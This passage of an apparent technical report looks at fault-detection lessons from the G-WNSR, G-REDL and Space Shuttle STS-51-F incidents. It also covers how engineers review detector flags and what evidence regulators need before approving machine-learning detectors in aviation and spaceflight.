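The bearing failed about four flying hours after the first high reading. The company allowed up to five flying hours between downloads, and the UK limit was 25. If the first high reading had come just after a download, the bearing could have failed before anyone had a chance to see the reading.

HUMS also left most of each flight unrecorded. It sampled the sensors in turn, recording at least ten seconds of data from the tail rotor and then processing it for about a minute and a half. A full cycle took eight minutes, so HUMS recorded each sensor for only about 2% of cruising time. It collected data from the tail rotor gearbox only in steady cruise, so it recorded none when the helicopter first swung to the right.

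Sikorsky later checked whether a different limit would have given an earlier warning and found that it wouldn't. New calculations focused on this bearing would have extended the warning to just over 16 flying hours. This is encouraging, but Sikorsky developed them after the failure, so they still need to be tested on a bearing whose outcome isn't known in advance.

More sensitive monitoring also leads operators to remove more parts without unusual wear. In 2015, Sikorsky had raised the limit to 2.5 for users of the newer software because a manufacturing problem was causing many false alerts. It restored the limit of 1.75 after the accident. Operators then reported inspecting 253 helicopters and removed 19 shafts, 10 of them because the ratio was above 1.75. Only one of the 19 had a bearing with unusual wear, so at least nine of the ten shafts removed for a high ratio did not.

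### The recommendations and Europe's response

The AAIB made two recommendations to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It called for research into collecting vibration data more often, and it asked EASA to require that software analyse the data in near real time and show crews any reading above its limit, at least before take-off and after landing.

In 2020 EASA agreed with the aim of the first recommendation and planned a research project. In December 2025 it decided that commissioning the research would not be an effective way to improve safety. In its reply, published in the AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, EASA said that modern systems can complete a cycle within a few minutes, and that the main obstacle is the steady flight they need for valid readings. The AAIB accepted the reply as adequate.

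The second recommendation ended in disagreement. EASA revised its guidance for large helicopters in December 2024 but left cockpit indications optional. The group that drafted the guidance, which included the manufacturers, considered requiring them unjustified and "potentially counterproductive". EASA also argued that it is very difficult to make a system reliable enough for pilots to land immediately on its warnings.

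The AAIB replied that it had limited its recommendation to the periods before take-off and after landing to avoid that problem. It rated EASA's response "not adequate" and closed the recommendation because EASA planned no further action. The record, updated in January 2026, shows the recommendation as closed without the change the AAIB wanted.

The AAIB has the stronger case on G-WNSR itself. It found that near-real-time data would have given the pilots at least two chances to abandon the flight before departure. There was also a precedent in two earlier accidents to EC225 Super Pumas, where a vibration indicator could have revealed the failing gearbox shaft less than five flying hours ahead. The manufacturer later added a cockpit indication for it.

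The S-92A inspections lend some support to EASA's caution, because a cockpit warning set at 1.75 could have stranded helicopters on remote platforms when their bearings were healthy. A higher cockpit limit might avoid many of those warnings. G-WNSR produced two readings close to 17 on the evening before the accident, so even a warning set at 10 would have alerted the pilots before they left Aberdeen. The AAIB doesn't give the ratios for the ten removed shafts, which are needed to calculate how many false warnings that limit would have prevented.

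### The metal particle on G-REDL

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor gearbox of the Super Puma helicopter G-REDL broke up in flight over the North Sea. Werfelman (2012) reports that all 16 people on board died, and that the cause was a fatigue fracture in one of the gearbox's planet gears, which circle a central gear.

The gearbox had two kinds of automated monitoring, neither based on machine learning. Magnetic detectors caught metal particles in the oil, and HUMS tracked vibration. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, maintenance staff saw a HUMS alert about a particle on 25 March. They found one on the detector for the gearbox section containing the planet gears, 36 flying hours before the accident.

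The staff responded to the alert, but the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) concludes that because of the actions they took, nobody recognised the particle as a sign that a planet gear was deteriorating. Their response included "close monitoring", according to IMechE, the UK's professional body for mechanical engineers. They didn't examine a ring of magnets inside the gearbox. These magnets made debris from the planet gears less likely to reach the detector, so examining them might have revealed more metal.

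After 25 March, the existing detection methods gave no further sign of the damage. Engineers who expected a serious fault to shed more metal or change the vibration could have taken this as reassurance. FlightGlobal reports that HUMS had recorded particle indications that could have given advance warning, but nobody on the ground noticed them. The helicopter also had no alert to tell the pilots when a particle was detected.

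In the 2002 case of the cracked pinion, engineers also had a chip warning and no HUMS vibration alert, but they removed the gearbox and found the crack, while G-REDL's gearbox stayed in service. In both cases, the particle was better evidence than the lack of a vibration alert. They don't show how often a particle is harmless, so they can't justify removing a gearbox after every chip warning.

### The Leicester crash

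A tail-rotor bearing also failed on G-VSKP, a Leonardo AW169 that lost tail-rotor control and crashed at the football stadium in Leicester in October 2018. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Leonardo AW169, G-VSKP* (2023) examines other failed bearings found in emergency checks after the crash.

G-VSKP, the AW169 that crashed, carried a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS). HUMS can reveal a failing bearing only if a sensor picks up the vibration from the damage, the software calculates a value that responds to it, and the damage develops slowly enough for someone to read the result. On the S-92A, Sikorsky had written a tool for the bearing that failed, and the tool recorded signs of the failure before it happened. Without equivalent evidence for the AW169, the crash can't be counted as a case of engineers overlooking or misreading a HUMS flag.

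### Two failed sensors on a Space Shuttle engine

When a fixed rule controls a machine directly, a false reading can do harm before anyone can question it. On 29 July 1985, Space Shuttle mission STS-51-F was 5 minutes and 43 seconds into its climb when two temperature readings from a turbopump on the centre engine rose above their redline. The engine's controller shut it down, as programmed. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* records that the shutdown caused the programme's first "abort to orbit", in which the Shuttle enters a lower orbit than planned.

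After the center engine shut down on shuttle mission 51-F, NASA's engineers reviewed the data and concluded that the engine had probably been healthy. *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), in the agency's Houston newsletter, names failed sensors as the probable cause.

Two sensors protect against a false shutdown only if they are unlikely to fail together. The Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* describes a weakness that both sensors could share. An investigator found that the sensor wire weakened at 1,970 degrees Fahrenheit, a temperature the manufacturer reached when joining the sensor's parts. The manufacturer then lowered the joining temperature to 1,800 degrees, still 500 degrees above the upper limit for safe engine operation.

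About two and a half minutes after the shutdown, a temperature sensor on the right engine also began to fail. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, recognised the pattern from the centre engine. Thirty-three seconds after she first noticed the problem, mission control radioed the crew to set "main engine limits to inhibit", which stopped the limits from shutting down another engine. The Shuttle reached orbit on its two remaining engines and completed the mission.

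Howard had just watched a similar failure and could see that the new readings were behaving oddly, which was evidence the software didn't use. Her decision was still a serious risk, because with the limits inhibited, a turbopump that was really overheating would no longer have caused a shutdown. An instruction to override suspicious limits would be dangerous without comparable evidence that the sensor was at fault.

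### A test firing that stopped early

A fixed rule also cut short the Green Run firing of January 2021, but here the readings were real. SpaceNews reports that the hydraulic pressure and fluid level in the unit that steers Engine 2 fell below their limits within milliseconds, about a second after a series of steering movements began. The software ended the test and shut down the hydraulic unit in case it was faulty.

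The rule had therefore detected a real change, but its limits were too strict for such hard steering. Boeing's *SLS Green Run test update* (2021) says that the limits were there to protect a stage that NASA intended to fly. Stopping was reasonable with irreplaceable hardware on the stand, even though the shutdown turned out to be unnecessary.

NASA then relaxed the limits. A team could do the same to explain away a real fault, so the evidence for the change matters. NASA and Boeing reviewed data from the firing and the seven earlier tests in the campaign before deciding that a longer firing would pose minimal risk. The longer firing succeeded, which supports their judgement.

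NASA traced the separate "major component failure" reading on Engine 4 to a faulty electrical harness and repaired the wiring. Changing a limit would have been the wrong fix for that fault, as replacing a sensor would have been for the problem on Engine 2.

### Would a learned detector have done better?

The monitoring on G-WNSR, G-REDL, STS-51-F and the Space Launch System used fixed rules, so these cases can't show how accurate a learned detector would be. They also can't show how often people misread automated warnings, because investigators study failures, and there is rarely a public report when engineers heed a warning and replace a bearing in time.

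Some of the problems would have occurred with any detector. On G-WNSR, the rule had already identified the failing bearing, but engineers missed the reading because of a confusing graph and a forgotten conversation. A more accurate score on the same graph would have been just as easy to miss. A score from a neural network might have been even easier to dismiss, because the engineers couldn't have related it to a physical quantity such as vibration energy.

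Better detection wouldn't necessarily solve the timing problem either. The AAIB quotes the CAA's tail-rotor study, which used GE's detector. The study concluded that warnings of tail-rotor faults were unlikely to come much before the end of the flight preceding the failure. It therefore recommended an onboard indication after each flight, much like the one EASA later declined to require.

The S-92A rule also shares a weakness with learned detectors, because it calculates each helicopter's baseline from 200 past readings. If a bearing is already vibrating at twice the healthy level during those readings, its vibration has to reach 3.5 times the healthy level before its ratio to the baseline crosses 1.75.

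A learned detector might have helped most on STS-51-F. If it had learned how an engine's temperatures, pressures and pump speeds normally change together, it could have shown that only the temperature readings did not fit the pattern, suggesting that the sensors were at fault. But the controller could not have decided from a high novelty score alone whether to keep the engine running.

In the Space Launch System test, a learned detector could easily have made the same mistake as the fixed limits. The stage had never steered its engines that hard while they were firing, so there were no earlier data to show that the drop in hydraulic pressure was normal.

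## Reviewing flagged and unflagged data before a hardware decision

Before engineers fire an engine again or release an aircraft, they have to decide what each flag means and how far to trust the unflagged data. NASA, EUMETSAT and the German Space Operations Center have each published parts of a procedure for doing this. The order of the steps below and the table entries marked as inference go beyond what those organisations describe.

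| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Confirm that the data are complete and the detector ran** | Data without a score can't produce a flag | EUMETSAT practice, extended by inference |
| **2. Read the critical channels with the flags hidden** | Engineers who see the flags first may search less | Inference from breast-cancer screening |
| **3. Open the flags** | They may reveal faults the engineer overlooked | EUMETSAT and German practice |
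| **4. Check the sensor against an independent measurement** | A bad sensor can imitate a fault | NASA practice |
| **5. Look for a physical cause** | An unexplained fault may return | NASA practice |
| **6. Record the disposition** | Later reviewers need the evidence | NASA practice |
| **7. Have a second person approve any dismissal on a critical part** | A wrong dismissal wastes a correct flag | Inference from NASA's problem reports |
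| **8. Sample the unflagged data** | Missed faults produce no flags to review | Inference |

### Before opening the flags

A channel may have no flags because its data looked normal or because the detector never scored the data. EUMETSAT's nearest-neighbour detector discards any orbit with an unexpected amount of data, since gaps would cause false flags. But a fault that resets a computer can also interrupt the telemetry, so a discarded orbit may be the one containing the fault. Trollope and colleagues describe a separate morning report that shows the on-call engineer the previous day's operations, unexpected events and data gaps.

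The detector's report could also give the number of orbits it expected, scored, discarded and masked on each channel. If it discarded 8 of a week's 100 orbits, a report without flags covers only 92. Before each review, engineers could run an old recording with a known anomaly through the detector to check that it still flags the anomaly.

The reason for reading critical channels before looking at the flags comes from medicine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, considered software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Examining the X-ray before seeing the marks protects readers better against bias from the software, but seeing both together is faster. The researchers warned that readers may slip into the faster method without noticing if nothing in the set-up prevents it. Telemetry review software could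 prevent it by hiding the flags until the engineer has saved a note of anything odd.

### From a flag to a disposition

Engineers should start with the flags on critical parts, including those with low scores or low priority, because a dangerous fault can have a low score. According to Helmsauer and colleagues, ATHMoS gives high priority only to deviations that also appear in neighbouring windows. This removes many false alarms, but a weak, brief disturbance may cross the threshold in only one window and so get low priority.

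The sensor check comes next because some failed sensors give believable readings. Howell (1987), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle*, counted 26 failures of one model of temperature sensor on the Shuttle engine's fuel turbine. In 22 of them, the engine's computer immediately rejected the reading as impossible. The other four sensors first gave readings that falsely indicated a dangerously hot turbine. A second sensor of the same design may share the defect, so a different type of sensor or a related quantity, such as a pressure, is a better check. An engineer who concludes that the sensor has failed still needs other evidence that the part it was monitoring is healthy.

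Investigators can also stop too early. Boeing's Starliner capsule had anomalies on two uncrewed test flights before it first carried astronauts in June 2024. The second of those test flights had to continue without three thrusters that had been declared failed. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later said the investigations of both flights had often stopped at the direct cause or accepted the problem as unexplained. He also said some diagnoses were wrong because investigators had not followed the data to a logical conclusion. The capsule returned from the crewed flight without its two astronauts. NASA attributes the problems on that flight to a mix of hardware failures, gaps in qualification, and failings in leadership and culture, so a better data review alone might not have prevented them.

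NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* gives each problem two ratings. The first rates the effect from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major), ignoring any backup equipment. The second runs from 1 (known cause, certain remedy) to 4 (unknown cause, uncertain remedy). On the second scale, a flag that goes away on its own for no known reason should receive a 4, because the fault may come back.

Accepting the hardware and labelling the data as nominal should be separate decisions. Engineers might accept a small, unexplained temperature rise for one more flight but still want the detector to flag any similar rise. Some flags also take longer to review than the schedule allows. Trollope and colleagues expect that a team may need much more than a day to recognise a change in behaviour properly. If the next firing is tomorrow, the flag should stay open, and someone with authority over the schedule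 has to decide whether to wait.

### Approving a dismissal

NASA requires an independent review before anyone closes a problem report, and reviewers can send a report back for more work. The most critical reports, rated "Red Flag," also go to project managers, who NASA says assess the remaining risk to the mission. But a dismissed flag may never become a problem report, in which case it wouldn't get this review. Requiring a second signature on dismissals would mean that someone else checks them too.

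The second engineer should look at the data first, to avoid a shared mistake like the one on G-WNSR. If the two disagree, a third engineer or a pair of engineers could settle it, as readers did in a British breast-screening trial, according to NEJM Clinician.

Limiting this rule to critical parts keeps it workable, because someone who has to approve hundreds of correct dismissals will probably start signing without looking.

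### What independent reading adds

Suppose engineers working without a detector find 80% of faults, and a detector flags 95%. If the engineers read only the flagged data and wrongly dismiss 10% of the true flags, they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of faults. If they dismiss 20%, they catch 76%, which is fewer than they would find without the detector. The two approaches catch the same share of faults when engineers dismiss about 16% of the true flags, because 0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.80.

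If an engineer first reads everything without the flags, the detector only has to reveal the faults that the engineer missed. For an engineer who finds a share e of faults, a detector that flags a share t and a wrong-dismissal rate d:

share caught = e + (1 − e) · t · (1 − d)

With a dismissal rate of 10%, this is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 97%.

| Review method | Wrong dismissals | Faults caught |
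|---|---|---|
| **Engineer alone** | – | 80% |
| **Flagged data only** | 10% | 85.5% |
| **Flagged data only** | 20% | 76% |
| **Everything first, then flags** | 10% | 97% |
| **Everything first, then flags** | 20% | 95% |

Independent reading therefore makes wrong dismissals much less harmful. A second approver also helps. One who catches half of the wrong dismissals would cut their rate from 20% to 10%, raising the share of faults caught by the flagged-only review from 76% to 85.5%. A better detector can't solve the problem alone, because even if it flagged every fault, a flagged-only review that wrongly dismissed 10% of them would catch only 90%.

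### Shared blind spots

The 97% figure assumes that the engineer and the detector miss faults independently, so that the detector flags 95% of the faults the engineer overlooked. It also assumes that engineers dismiss flags on those faults no more often than other flags. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a faint fault is hard for people and software alike. Strigini and colleagues express the overlap as:

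P(both miss) = P(detector misses) · P(engineer misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for the engineer to catch also tend to be hard for the detector. If their misses are independent, it is zero, and both miss 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of faults. Suppose instead that a fifth of faults are subtle. The engineer misses 60% of the subtle faults and 10% of the rest, while the detector misses 21% of the subtle faults and 1% of the rest. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 5%, but 2.6% of faults now get past both, and the review catches about 96% instead of 97%. In the worst case, the engineer overlooks every fault that the detector misses, and the review catches 93.5%.

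Engineers could lower the figure further by dismissing correct flags, since someone who has already read a channel and seen nothing wrong may be quick to reject a flag on it. If they dismissed half of the flags on faults they had overlooked, the worst case would fall to 87.5%. It would stay at or above 80% as long as they read the data carefully and kept their own findings when the detector raised no flag.

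Breast screening gives some idea of how much a second reader adds in practice. ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* cites studies in which a second human reader raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%. If each reader independently found 80% of cancers, the increase would be 20%. The smaller increases in the studies suggest that readers tend to miss the same cancers, but this is weak evidence, because the increase would be only 10% if each reader independently found 90%.

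A detector is most useful if it finds what people miss. In an invented example from Strigini and colleagues, readers using detection software missed 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss the easy cases reduced the miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases, a tenth of the total, reduced it to 17.1%.

### When nobody can read everything

Reading a whole satellite's data independently takes far too long. At one minute per channel, 1,000 channels take nearly 17 hours, and the 46,000 on a Sentinel-3 satellite take more than 750 hours. Qian, DeJong and colleagues describe manual detection as a bottleneck that gets worse as fleets grow (*Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They work for Calian, which deploys anomaly detection software, but the reading times above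 support their point.

Fatigue can also remove most of the benefit. If long hours reduce the engineer's own hit rate to 60% and raise wrong dismissals to 30%, the two-stage review catches about 87% of faults. A fresh engineer who reads only the flagged data and wrongly dismisses 10% of the faults in it catches nearly as many in much less time.

One compromise is to reserve independent reading for channels where a missed fault could destroy the hardware. If those channels contain half of all faults, and engineers read only flagged data on the others, they would find about 91% of faults under the earlier assumptions. They can also read the other channels independently in rotation. A team that reads 50 of 1,000 channels a week covers them all in 20 weeks. That may be enough for slow ageing, but it could be too slow for a fault like the one in XMM-Newton's thermostat, which failed in two months.

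Engineers could also spend less time on familiar anomalies and more on new ones. Qian and colleagues use one kind of model to find new anomalies and another, trained on labelled examples, to recognise recurring ones, each with its own recovery procedure. Early labels need care because teams often reclassify an anomaly as they learn more about its cause.

Replacing people entirely has less support. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial of 31,057 women that compared two readers with one reader using software. According to ecancer, the conclusion was that software could be an alternative to the second reader. A person still read every X-ray, so the trial doesn't support reading only what the software marks.

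### Sampling unflagged data and testing attention

EUMETSAT's engineers already review some data regardless of flags, using monthly reports that show long-term trends for each of the satellite's subsystems. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged data would add data that nobody had a reason to choose. Engineers could also include stretches that scored just below the alarm threshold and periods that the software masked, but they should count these separately, because only the random sample shows what typical unflagged data contain.

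Sampling can't measure the miss rate on mature hardware. In the earlier example, about one unflagged test in 1,900 had a fault, so a sample of 100 would have only a 5% chance of including one. Sampling is useful there mainly for exposing larger mistakes, such as a mask left on too long, and for keeping engineers familiar with ordinary data.

To measure reviewers' attention, a team can insert recordings of known faults into a copy of the review data, without telling reviewers which recordings were inserted, and remove them before anyone decides on the hardware. The ATHMoS team already inserts artificial anomalies, but to test the detector rather than the engineers. It takes time to collect enough results for a precise estimate. If reviewers find 16 of 20 inserted faults, their true hit rate could be between 56% and 94% at 95% confidence. Too many inserted faults would also make reviewers more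 alert than usual. Strigini and colleagues raise the same concern about screening trials, where cancers make up a far larger share of cases than the under 1% found in the screened population.

Comparing reviews with and without the detector would show whether it helps. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer aid. They warn that common assessment methods can miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse.

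### When software should act first

Automatic shutdown makes sense if damage would develop before a person could respond, stopping is safer than continuing, and false shutdowns are rare enough. Satellites usually handle their most urgent faults on board because waiting for controllers on the ground would take too long.

The Shuttle's main engines had an even shorter time limit. A fixed rule, with no machine learning, counted a turbine temperature as dangerous once it had stayed above the redline for 40 milliseconds. That was still too late to prevent heat damage in the June 2000 engine test with tape in the fuel system.

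Howell estimated the risks of flying with and without this protection on the fuel turbines of all three engines.

| Risk per launch | No automatic shutdown | Older sensors | Newer sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Undetected overheating** | 3.3% | 0.0016% | 0.0002% |
| **False shutdown** | None | 0.11% | 0.016% |

If both outcomes are equally bad, the protection reduces the total risk by a factor of 29 with the older sensors and 199 with the newer ones. These estimates are uncertain because the 3.3% is based on five overheating events and the newer sensors had little test history. However, the reductions are so large that the protection would still lower the risk if the estimates were considerably wrong.

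Howell also calculated that about 97% of the rule's shutdowns with the older sensors would follow real overheating. The learned detector in the mature-hardware example had a precision of 16%, so if it controlled engine shutdowns, about five out of six would be false. A detector like that should be used to alert people, and a better-tested rule should control the shutdown.

### Sensor voting

Voting guards against a false shutdown by requiring several sensors to agree. On the Shuttle engine's fuel turbine, both temperature sensors normally had to exceed the redline to trigger a shutdown. If the computer had rejected one sensor for an impossible reading, the other could trigger a shutdown alone. If the computer had rejected both, the engine kept running without this protection.

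In Howell's model, about 85% of false shutdowns happened after one of the two sensors had dropped out and the other failed too. A third sensor reduces this weakness because it leaves two readings to compare after one fails.

| Shutdown rule | False shutdown | Missed overheating |
|---|---|---|
| **One sensor** | 1% | 1% |
| **Either of two** | 2% | 0.01% |
| **Both of two** | 0.01% | 2% |
| **Any two of three** | 0.03% | 0.03% |

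With two sensors, engineers have to choose which error to reduce, while two-out-of-three voting reduces both.

Howell's model also assumes that sensors fail independently, but sensors of the same design can share a defect. If a tenth of the false high readings came from a defect that affected all three sensors at once, the risk of a false shutdown under two-out-of-three voting would rise from 0.03% to about 0.12%. According to the Los Angeles Times, such a weakness caused the false shutdown on STS-51-F, and the engine manufacturer had known about it for almost two years. Using sensors of different designs, with separate wiring, would make their failures more independent.

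## Getting a detector approved for safety-critical use

An operator can often run a detector alongside existing inspections without proving that the detector works. Skipping an inspection because of the detector's output requires much stronger evidence, because a fault the detector misses may not be found in time.

### Advisory use and maintenance credit

An advisory tool adds information, but every existing inspection still goes ahead. A tool has maintenance credit if the regulator has agreed that the tool's output can replace or postpone an inspection. GE's detector was advisory in the Bristow trials. It read the output of the existing HUMS and, according to the CAA, did not affect that system.

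The term "credit" dates from the first helicopter HUMS, which operators chose to install in the early 1990s. According to Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, regulators approved the installations as harmless to the aircraft but didn't approve what the systems were supposed to do. The industry called this "no hazard, no credit".

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines "credit" more broadly. In *AC 43-218*, its guidance on aircraft health monitoring, credit means design approval for a system that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance practices, so approval for an extra check can also count. The requirements are strictest when the system's output is the only basis for deciding that part of an aircraft is safe to operate.

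SAE International, an engineering standards body, reports that regulators have let several manufacturers use engine monitoring to extend inspection intervals. This doesn't show that regulators have approved a learned detector for the same use.

### The evidence needed for one bearing

Suppose technicians inspect a helicopter gearbox bearing every 50 flying hours. The operator then adds a vibration detector and gradually relies on it more.

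| Detector's role | Inspections | If the detector misses a defect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisory** | Every 50 hours | The next inspection may find it | The tool doesn't disturb the aircraft or existing monitoring, and its false alarms are manageable |
| **Postpones inspections** | Every 200 hours | The defect can grow for up to four times as long | Also the hit rate on small defects, the warning time, and proof that the data arrive |
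| **Replaces inspections** | Only after a flag | Probably nothing finds it before failure | Also performance at least as good as the inspection's, for every defect the inspection would find |

Suppose the existing inspection catches 90% of dangerous defects, the detector catches 80%, and their misses are independent. If the operator uses both, 2% of dangerous defects get past. If the detector replaces the inspection, 20% do, twice as many as with the inspection alone.

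To match the inspection, the detector needs a hit rate of at least 90%. To show this with 95% confidence, it must catch 29 independent defects without a miss. If one inspection in 200 finds a defect, collecting 29 from normal service would take about 5,800 inspections, or 290,000 flying hours. That is nearly 14 times the length of the two Bristow trials combined. Seeded faults would give results sooner, but they are weaker evidence.

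A high hit rate is also not enough if the warning comes too late. The S-92A bearing failed about four flying hours after its first high reading, while UK rules allowed 25 hours between downloads. With downloads that far apart, even a detector that caught every such failure could not have justified dropping an inspection.

### How an advisory tool becomes decisive

An advisory detector can become decisive without any change to its approval. In the bearing example, technicians might inspect less carefully because the detector hasn't flagged anything. If they then find only 50% of defects instead of 90%, the detector and inspection together miss 10%, the same as inspection alone did before. The operator has then lost the entire benefit of the detector, even though the maintenance schedule looks unchanged.

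Engineers may rely on a system for safety even when its approval contains no evidence of how often it misses faults, and labels don't prevent this. HUMS without credit required a note that read "No safety benefit is obtained from the installation of the system". A comment published by EASA called the note false, because HUMS data can prompt maintenance before a potentially catastrophic failure. The objection is reasonable, but it also shows that engineers may rely on HUMS for safety despite the note.

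Under EASA's (2026) proposal for AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its task) if people fully and independently verify its output. If safety depends on output that nobody has checked this thoroughly, the proposal calls for qualification, with stricter demands where the risk is higher.

By this test, many supposedly advisory detectors would need qualification. An engineer who reviews every flag but never looks at unflagged data has verified only part of the detector's output, because that output also determines, in effect, which channels nobody reads.

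Operators can watch for this shift. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, suggests measuring how often people override an AI system and how long they spend on the task. Operators could also track how many unflagged channels engineers open, and treat any decision to shorten a manual review as a new use of the detector that needs approval.

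### Rules for aircraft

The FAA's main guidance for helicopter HUMS is MG 15, part of Advisory Circular 29-2C. It applies to companies seeking approval for systems on large helicopters. They don't have to follow it, but those who don't must satisfy the FAA in another way.

*HUMS* (Lougee, 2002) lists the main elements of the approval process. The applicant assesses the whole chain from sensor to maintenance action to determine how serious a wrong result could be. To get credit, the applicant then has to validate the monitoring technique, the algorithm, the measured quantities and the criteria for rejecting a part. The applicant can lower the criticality by adding protection, such as a separate inspection.

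MG 15 covers ground analysis tools, including off-the-shelf computers and software. A wrong result from a ground computer can lead to a faulty helicopter being released for flight as easily as a wrong result on board. The guidance predates today's machine-learning detectors, and by early 2015 the FAA was planning to review it, according to Aerossurance's *EASA & FAA HUMS / VHM Developments*.

AC 43-218, an advisory circular the FAA updated in December 2025, covers commercial operators and shared-ownership fleets. AIN's *FAA Issues Guidance for Aircraft Health Programs* (2022) explains that the circular helps them get authorization to use health monitoring, including analysis on the ground, to meet maintenance requirements. *Regulatory Aspects For Health Management In Aviation*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, warns that existing guidance covers only parts of the health management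 chain and leaves gaps during development.

EASA classifies AI by how it works with people. Level 0 software analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. Level 1 software helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 software makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 software may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

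A detector that sends flags to an engineer would normally be Level 1, but the level doesn't indicate how dangerous a mistake would be. For example, a Level 1 detector that replaces a gearbox inspection could do far more harm than a Level 2 system that reschedules routine work.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover AI assistance and teaming between people and AI. The proposal is not yet binding. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. However, EASA's summary of its AI work for a conference that September lists only the first.

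EASA's separate guidance is also unfinished. The agency released a draft adding Level 3 in June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August. EASA names predictive maintenance as a use of AI, so its framework could apply to ground tools. The burden would depend on how much people rely on those tools.

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft systems, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee started in 2019 and was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027.

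The draft is not binding, and even after publication an applicant would normally need a regulator to accept the standard as a way of meeting the rules. The committee's work extends to ground systems, but the standard's title refers to "aeronautical systems and equipment", so it may not cover a maintenance company's analysis software. Any draft requirements for data, performance, explanation or human oversight may also change before publication.

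### Rules for spacecraft and test stands

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which includes ESA, national agencies and industry associations, published its *Machine learning handbook* in November 2024. The handbook offers guidance rather than requirements, and it excludes software in Category A, the most critical class. It covers ground and flight use and lists health monitoring as an application.

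The handbook recommends a "safety cage", in which conventional software runs alongside the learned model and keeps the system away from dangerous states. A simple version for telemetry would keep the existing limit checks and let the detector add alarms but never cancel one.

Binding European requirements may follow. The ECSS (2025) document list from November includes a new standard for machine-learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, but being listed doesn't mean the standard is in force. ESA is also testing verification methods on three applications, including anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, and intends to use this work to help extend the handbook.

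NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) sets binding requirements for software created by or for the agency's projects and facilities, which can include analysis tools at a NASA test stand. It applies to contractors only as far as their contracts specify, and a private company testing its own engine on its own stand isn't automatically covered.

The rules for NASA software depend on its class. *Verification and Validation of the OS and certification package* (Tashakkor, 2024) lists the factors that determine a program's class, including how critical the system is and how much people depend on it. A detector that began as an experiment may therefore need to be reclassified once engineers start using it to clear hardware for firing.

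NASA's handbook recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risks are under control. NASA (2026) also advises planning for traceability, reproducibility and independent assessment wherever AI affects the analysis of test data.

The published documents overlap considerably in what they expect from an applicant.

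| Guidance | Data | Performance | Explanation | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FAA, MG 15** | Validated measurements | Validated technique, algorithm and rejection criteria | Nothing specific to learned models | A defined maintenance action |
| **EASA framework** | Representative data with controlled selection and labels | Tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions | Enough for the user and the safety context | A realistic role, with training and a way to override |
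| **ECSS handbook** | Guidance on selecting, preparing and validating data | Tests that include robustness to changed inputs | Methods for interpreting a trained model | Classification by autonomy |
| **NASA handbook** | Recorded origins and monitoring for drift | Acceptance criteria set before use | Transparent, traceable and testable models | Limits on authority, with measured oversight |

EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. An engineer who has to clear 500 flags by morning doesn't have time to assess each one properly, even with the authority to reject any of them.

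### What the approval file should contain

An approval file should let someone outside the project see what the detector can do and when to stop using it. NASA's minimum set includes an assessment of whether AI is suitable, an evaluation plan, reports on the data, a safety case and a plan for replacing the model. SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* provides a checklist for ground equipment and matches the rigour to the possible consequences for the aircraft.

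For the invented bearing, a file that draws on these documents could include the following entries.

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Review data after each download and extend the inspection interval from 50 to 200 hours |
| **Covered failure modes** | Wear and surface damage that change the bearing's vibration |
| **Known blind spots** | Corrosion with no effect on vibration, and damage that becomes dangerous between downloads |
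| **Test evidence** | Hits, misses and warning times by defect size, helicopter and flight condition |
| **Change control** | A frozen model, with all known defects rerun before any new version enters service |
| **Fallback** | A return to 50-hour inspections if data are missing or the detector fails its daily check |

The statement of intended use should include what the detector must not do, such as clear a bearing for further use after a metal-chip warning. The approval file should explain why a simpler rule isn't enough, since NASA recommends machine learning only when engineers can't write explicit rules or the problem is inherently statistical.

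The evidence for a detector needs to cover its blind spots in as much detail as its successes. The planet gears that failed on the helicopter G-REDL sit in a part of the gearbox where sensors are hard to install. Aerossurance's *EASA HUMS / VHM Research Developments* lists the obstacles, including rotation, oil, heat, little space and the difficulty of sending power and signals through the metal casing. Later research found that internal sensors were feasible and detected faults better than external ones. If a detector uses only external sensors, more training data won't help it find faults whose signals don't reach those sensors.

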